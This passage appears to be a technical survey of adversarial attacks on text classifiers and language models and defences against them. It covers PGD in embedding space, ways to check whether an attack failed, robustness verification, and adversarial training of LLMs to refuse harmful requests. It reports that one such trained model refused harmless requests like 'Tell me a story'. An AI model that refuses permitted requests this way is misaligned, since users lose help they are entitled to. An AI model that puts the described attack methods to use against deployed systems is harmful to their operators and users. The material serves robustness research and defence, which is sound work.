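| Compare with a single step of size ε | PGD causes more errors | The search gets stuck |
| Double the steps and add restarts | Accuracy hardly changes | The search has not converged |
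| Change the loss | Accuracy hardly changes | Vanishing gradients or a poor loss |
| Run an attack without gradients | It causes fewer errors than PGD | Masked gradients |

One way to check an attack is to run it with a very large perturbation budget, ε. With a big enough ε, the attack could replace every embedding of a positive review with those of a negative one. If the model still labels the review positive, this suggests a fault in the attack, unless the model gives every text the same label. The step size has to grow with ε so that the attack can still reach the edge of the permitted region. This check doesn't suit an attack restricted to synonyms, because there may be no permitted text that should get a different label.

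Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. For 100 texts, that means a million forward passes, which would take 3 to 19 hours without batching at the speeds given earlier. Each perturbation must stay within the same budget as the attack. With a per-token budget, each editable token should move by ε in its own random direction.

Testers should also compare PGD with random noise text by text. PGD could cause 500 errors and random noise only 20, yet PGD could still have missed 15 of those 20. The tester should examine those 15 texts for masked gradients.

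On common image datasets with ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though attacks on some models have needed a million. They argue that an attacker who can compute 100 steps can nearly always compute 1,000, so a claim of robustness should not depend on a low step limit. Doubling the number of steps is a practical way to check whether the limit affects the result.

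Some attacks don't need access to the model's gradients. SPSA, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed points. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so scaling the logits can't affect it. A tester can run either one on the embeddings within the same budget as PGD. TextFooler is not a direct substitute, because it may replace a word with one whose embedding lies outside that budget. If TextFooler succeeds where PGD fails, it may be because TextFooler is allowed to make larger changes.

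Another option is a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a similar, undefended model and tries them on the defended one. It doesn't need the defended model's gradients.

Some of this checking can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that detect failures during the search and a procedure for fixing them. Two of the failures it describes were previously unknown and affected many popular attack implementations.

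Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Evaluators must also adapt the attack to the defence, because the default settings suit the models that earlier researchers tuned them on.

### What the path of an attack reveals

If a rising loss shows that an attack is working, a tester might hope that a slower rise shows a more robust model. Durgule tested this idea in 2026 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The study compared three copies of a small convolutional network, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at different budgets. The table gives their accuracies on 10,000 images, unaltered and under the 20-step attack described earlier:

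| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule also recorded every step of a single PGD run against each network, using 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust models from weak ones.

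The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points and similar curves are to be expected. Curves recorded at ε = 0.2 would be a fairer test.

The study has better evidence about the direction of the gradient. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the other network. The two networks had nearly equal robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, so a steady gradient direction was a poor indicator of robustness, at least in these two cases.

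Durgule found the number of steps before the first error more informative. This is partly true by definition, since the share of images that survive all 20 steps is close to the robust accuracy for a single start. The number of steps can still show whether errors appear immediately or only near the end. If they appear only near the end, a longer attack would probably find more.

A result at one perturbation budget, ε, is not enough to show that a model is robust. Doubling ε reduced the robust accuracy of one network from 73.0% to 8.4%. A plot of accuracy against ε would reveal such a drop.

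### Comparing attacks of different strength

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared an image classifier with a text classifier and concluded that adversarial vulnerability is "strongly modality-dependent". Their image model, a small network trained on MNIST, classified 98.6% of unaltered digits correctly. PGD reduced this to 32.5% at ε = 0.15 and 0.4% at ε = 0.30, even though its 20 steps of 0.01 could move each pixel at most two thirds of the larger ε from its starting point.

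The text model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to detect spam in text messages. Its accuracy on unaltered messages was 98.7%. The researchers made a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages. They changed letters to digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added spaces and appended a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the edits made the model accept a message it had previously caught, and one message it had missed became easier to detect.

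These results can't show that the text model is more robust, because the experiments used different attacks as well as different data. PGD used the image model's gradients to search for errors across a whole test set, while the text experiment tried a few examples with fixed edits that didn't depend on the model's response. A comparable image experiment would add a fixed smudge to a few digits.

The small sample also limits what the result shows about the edits themselves. Even if ten detected messages had all still been detected after the edits, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

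Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that their text result doesn't show broad robustness. A stronger test would attack every spam message in the test set, using both PGD on the spam model's embeddings and a gradient-guided search over real tokens. It still wouldn't directly rank the two models, because an ε for pixels and an ε for embeddings define different threat models.

The image experiment has a similar problem. Rounding the attacked images to 16 brightness levels raised accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 32.5% to 46.6%. However, PGD had generated those images against the model without rounding. An attack that used BPDA to account for the rounding would probably lower the accuracy again.

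### Proving that no attack exists

A verifier can give a certified lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual inputs, that the correct label keeps the highest score at every point in the permitted region. Suppose it proves this for 20 of 100 inputs, and PGD fails to find an error on 45. The true robust accuracy on those 100 inputs is then between 20% and 45%, and the 25 inputs that survived PGD but were not verified are undecided.

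*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. The verifier bounds each non-linear operation from below and above with linear functions, and carries these bounds through the network. If the lower bound on the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score is positive, no permitted perturbation can change the predicted label.

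Attention is difficult because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the perturbed input. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 1 and 3, the method of Shi and colleagues uses

$$xy \ge x + y - 1.$$

At $x = 1.9$ and $y = 2.8$, the product is 5.32, but the lower bound is only 3.7. These gaps add up across layers, so the verifier may fail to certify a model that is robust.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add a bound that is tighter at the opposite corner. Here that bound is $xy \ge 3x + 2y - 6$, which gives 5.3 at the same point. Their strongest method mixes the two bounds and uses the Adam optimiser to find the proportions that give the best final result. They tested it on ten sentiment classifiers with 140 verification tasks each. On six-layer models, the largest ε it could certify was up to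 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method.

That is the best case, and the gain was small on one-layer models. The tests perturbed one word at a time under an $\ell_1$ budget, and the models had at most six layers. A larger certified ε protects against a real word replacement only if the new word's embedding is within ε of the original word's.

Like a failed attack, a failed proof of robustness is ambiguous. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) points out that a weak certificate could result from a fragile model or an imprecise verifier, and that we can't tell which unless we know the verifier's error. He proves that computing the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when two tokens can vary within boxes, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. The problem is tractable when each token can only be replaced by one from a list of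 substitutes. Ataei also gives a verifier with a known limit on its error. On GPT-2's attention heads, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of linear methods, but it covers only single heads, not whole classifiers.

Even an exact certificate applies only to the text the verifier computed it for. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs for every example in a test set guarantee nothing about a new input.

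## What does training against PGD do for text classifiers?

Adversarial training on examples produced by PGD can change a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text and its resistance to embedding-space attacks and to actual word substitutions. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others.

### The training loop and its cost

For each batch, the loop searches for perturbations that raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. With the functions from the section on custom attacks, it looks like this:

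```python
for batch, labels, editable in loader:
    delta, _ = pgd_attack(model, batch, labels, editable,
                          eps=eps, alpha=alpha, steps=3)
    model.train()
    embeds = model.get_input_embeddings()(batch["input_ids"])
    logits = encoder_logits(model, embeds + delta, batch)
    loss = torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy(logits, labels)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
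    optimizer.step()
```

Training updates the weights, so they can't stay frozen as they were when the aim was only to test the model. The weight update treats `delta` as a constant, so it doesn't differentiate through the search.

If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary weight update takes about three and a PGD step, which skips the weight gradients, takes about two. Three PGD steps and one update therefore take 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 units, three times as much as ordinary training. Computing weight gradients during the PGD steps and discarding them raises the total to 12. The code above takes about 11 units, because `pgd_attack` skips the weight gradients but makes two extra forward passes to check its results.

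### Reusing the gradients: FreeLB

FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the weight gradients that such code would discard. It computes them at each point the search visits and updates the weights once with their average:

$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, E + \delta^t, y).$$

With $K = 3$, FreeLB makes three full passes at three units each, so it also takes 9 units. For the same computation as an efficient PGD loop, the model trains on three perturbed versions of each text instead of one, so a batch of 32 texts acts like a batch of 96. However, the first version is only the random start, and the update never uses the point that the third step reaches.

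Zhu and colleagues keep the same dropout pattern for all the steps on a batch, because dropout would otherwise change the network between steps. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE, the small inference dataset, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

### Penalising changes in the output: SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, train on the unaltered text and add a penalty for how much a perturbation can change the model's output:

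$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x_i + \delta_i), f(x_i)\big) \Big].$$

Here $f$ gives the model's probabilities, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and $D$ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a perturbation changes a sentiment model's probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the penalty is 0.27, whichever label is correct. The penalty therefore also works on unlabelled text, but it does not correct a prediction that is wrong but stable under perturbation.

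The search has to start from a random perturbation because $D$ has its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero. SMART takes one step from that random start. Its ε is 0.00001 per coordinate, a thousandth of the 0.01 budget in the earlier BERT examples. Training at this size smooths the model around each training text, but the perturbations stay far from any other word's embedding.

SMART also has a second penalty, which discourages each weight update from changing the model's predictions too much. Removing the penalties one at a time shows that the adversarial one isn't always responsible for the gain:

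| Training of BERT | MNLI accuracy | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the update penalty | 85.4% | 71.2% |

On RTE, the update penalty alone achieves nearly the whole gain. On MNLI, most of the gain depends on the adversarial penalty.

### Accuracy on clean text

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for the vision transformer in ART's notebook, but it has more often raised accuracy on unaltered text. Miyato and colleagues reported these error rates for their LSTM classifiers. Virtual adversarial training uses a penalty similar to SMART's, and also uses unlabelled text where it is available.

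| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short review snippets) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

Adversarial training reduced the number of errors on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews by 295. Random noise of limited size lowered the error rate only to 7.20%, so most of this gain came from choosing the direction of the perturbation. When training also used unlabelled reviews, random noise lowered the error rate to 6.78%, a reduction about two fifths as large as that from virtual adversarial training.

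Virtual adversarial training made the Rotten Tomatoes classifier worse. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the penalty on millions of unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 short labelled ones, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

The gains on transformers are smaller. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. It raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and, with an ensemble of seven models per task, RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT gained 3.7 points on RTE but only 0.1 on SST-2, the sentiment task, and it lost accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. These results suggest that tripling the training computation would do little to improve accuracy on clean text for a developer with plenty of labelled reviews.

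### Resistance to embedding-space attacks

Zhu and colleagues also ran 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings of trained RoBERTa models and recorded the largest rise in loss for each text. The table gives the median rise. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task | Training | Score on clean text | Loss on clean text | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Ordinary | 69.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
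| CoLA | PGD | 70.8 | 0.0436 | 0.0128 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 71.4 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 91.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0102 |
| MRPC | PGD | 91.2 | 0.0054 | 0.0057 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 91.2 | 0.0027 | 0.0036 |

On MRPC, both kinds of adversarial training made the loss more stable, but the score on clean text fell by half a point. On CoLA, PGD training improved the clean score, but the PGD-trained model's loss rose 21 times as much under attack as the ordinary model's.

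On CoLA, the PGD-trained model's loss may have risen more because the model was much less confident on unaltered text, not because PGD training made it weaker. Cross-entropy changes more when a model is less confident. Relative to the clean loss, the PGD-trained model's loss rose less than the ordinary model's. A margin loss would give a fairer comparison. The test also doesn't measure how often an attack changes the label, because it used only texts that all the models classified correctly and budgets small enough that the reference model kept the right label.

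### Resistance to word substitutions

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven existing defences under the same attacks on BERT. The attacks could choose from at most 50 replacements per word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review. Each changed text also had to stay above a minimum similarity to the original. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 attacked texts per dataset and on the full clean test set. TextBugger is an attack that substitutes words.

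| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News | PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
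| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped against actual word substitutions, even though the training included no substituted words. FreeLB++, the benchmark's own variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the perturbation's size and takes more steps. It was the best defence in most comparisons, but on AG News, BERT-Attack succeeded slightly more often against it than against ordinary FreeLB. Even with FreeLB++, the attacks fooled the model on roughly half of the texts it had classified correctly.

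A separate experiment on AG News varied only the limit ε:

| Training | ε | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 or no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or no limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack increase with ε. Their figures support this for accuracy under TextFooler, but FreeLB's clean accuracy was lowest with no limit on perturbation size, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest at the smallest ε.

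Even without a limit, the size and number of steps restrict how far the search can move. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that longer searches produce examples too unlike real text to learn from. FreeLB's best result on AG News used about 30 steps, which takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

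The gains also depend on how much information the model's scores give the attack. SAFER is a defence that combines predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. When it used a majority vote instead of averaged logits, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, and its clean accuracy did not change. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the attack having less information to guide it. Anyone repeating the FreeLB++ test should also rescale the logits, as Raina and colleagues did, to rule out a similar effect from overconfidence.

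### Does the ball contain the synonyms?

Training inside a ball around each embedding would protect directly against synonym substitutions if the ball contained every acceptable replacement and no other words. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance in an embedding space, so by that definition a large enough ball in the same space contains them all.

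Distance between word embeddings doesn't match how readers judge synonyms, though. In the ordinary LSTM of Miyato and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of "good" by cosine distance were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. By this measure, a region around "good" large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad". Training the model to give the same label throughout that region would teach it to ignore the difference between praise and criticism.

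Adversarial training can correct part of this problem, but only if it also updates the embeddings. It can then lower the classifier's loss by moving words with opposite effects on the label further apart. After adversarial training, "bad" fell from third to nineteenth place among the neighbours of "good".

The ball can also be too small to contain word substitutions. In BERT, the embedding of a word of medium frequency is about 1.16 from its nearest neighbours. Replacing 13 words in a 44-word AG News item, roughly the most the benchmark allows, would move the whole embedding matrix by about $1.16\sqrt{13} = 4.2$. In the experiment on ε, a limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit, so the perturbations apparently never grew longer than 1, which is too short for even one typical replacement. Yet PGD training without a limit doubled accuracy under TextFooler compared with ε = 0.01. The benefit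 must therefore come partly from something other than training on a ball that contains the substitutions, perhaps from making the model's output change more slowly in directions that lead towards other words.

Dong and colleagues use the convex hull of a synonym list, which avoids both problems for the words on the list. But when Li and colleagues gave that defence a different list from the attacker's, its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 39.0% to 28.2%. Almost 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and the attacker's list covered 73% of those words' synonyms. A ball fits the synonyms less well but doesn't require guessing which list an attacker will use.

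### Larger language models

Developers use the same training on models that generate text, to make them refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* perturbs the embeddings of such requests with ten PGD steps and trains the model to refuse them. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The other, CAPO, discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

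The study compared these methods with R2D2, which searches over real tokens during training. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with either embedding method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, and R2D2's whole training took at least 299 times as much computation. Training with ten PGD steps is still about ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. A one-step version of CAPO gave similar robustness but a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

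Both methods made models of 2 to 7 billion parameters considerably more resistant to attacks that use real text. Fine-tuning without perturbations did not have this effect, which shows that the perturbations were responsible. One CAPO model resisted every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 requests, so its true failure rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. Two of the CAT models remained vulnerable to one of the three main attacks.

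The study also found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' losses under embedding attacks and under a token attack, and proposes using embedding attacks in evaluations as a substitute that takes less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four data points, so it only weakly supports that proposal.

Usefulness declined somewhat on standard benchmarks. Larger values of ε generally made models more robust but less useful, and at one extreme a model was highly robust but useless. Benchmarks can also miss refusals of harmless requests, because many omit the chat formatting that triggers them. The R2D2 model, for example, refused "Tell me a story" because its grammar resembled that of the harmful training examples. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless requests, though they also reacted partly to a request's style.

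Later work has tried to improve this balance. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT adds some real-token examples to the embedding perturbations and improves on CAT and CAPO with a similar running time. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theory of why embedding perturbations help against changes to the input. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound falls as the training perturbation radius grows.

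The bound also depends on the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches the input in different directions. If the matrix doubles a change in one direction, an embedding radius of 0.1 covers input changes of only 0.05 in that direction. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models under six attacks. However, the inputs in their theory are continuous vectors, so it doesn't explain why training on points between tokens should help against a change from one token to another.

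### Attacks the training did not cover

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. All three give a text a single score, so they are closer to classifiers than chat models are. The training loss was the ordinary loss plus the loss after one PGD step on the embeddings.

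The table compares each model before and after this training. The word-swap column gives the average number of edits an attack needed when a masked language model suggested the replacements, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. The next column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good text's score.

| Model | Edits needed by word swaps | Success of inserted sentences | Task score |
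|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT) | 33.9 → 36.2 | 31.2% → 28.2% | 57.0 → 58.1 |
| Reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 87.6 → 90.9 | 21.1% → 20.1% | 61.5 → 62.2 |
| Reward model (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 48.6 → 65.8 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 63.3 → 63.3 |

Task scores held steady or improved, but the training only slowed the word-swap attacks, which still succeeded at least 94.9% of the time. The attacks had up to 512 steps and didn't have to preserve the text's meaning, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues chose the large budget because smaller ones made the models look more robust than they were.

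PGD training gave little protection against inserted sentences, and increasing its strength didn't reliably help. Training directly on such insertions reduced their success rate against the reranker from 21.1% to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word swaps. Training on a combination of PGD, simple spelling and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps and insertions gave the broadest protection. It lowered the reward model's task score from 63.3 to 62.9, and word swaps still succeeded against that model 97% of the time.
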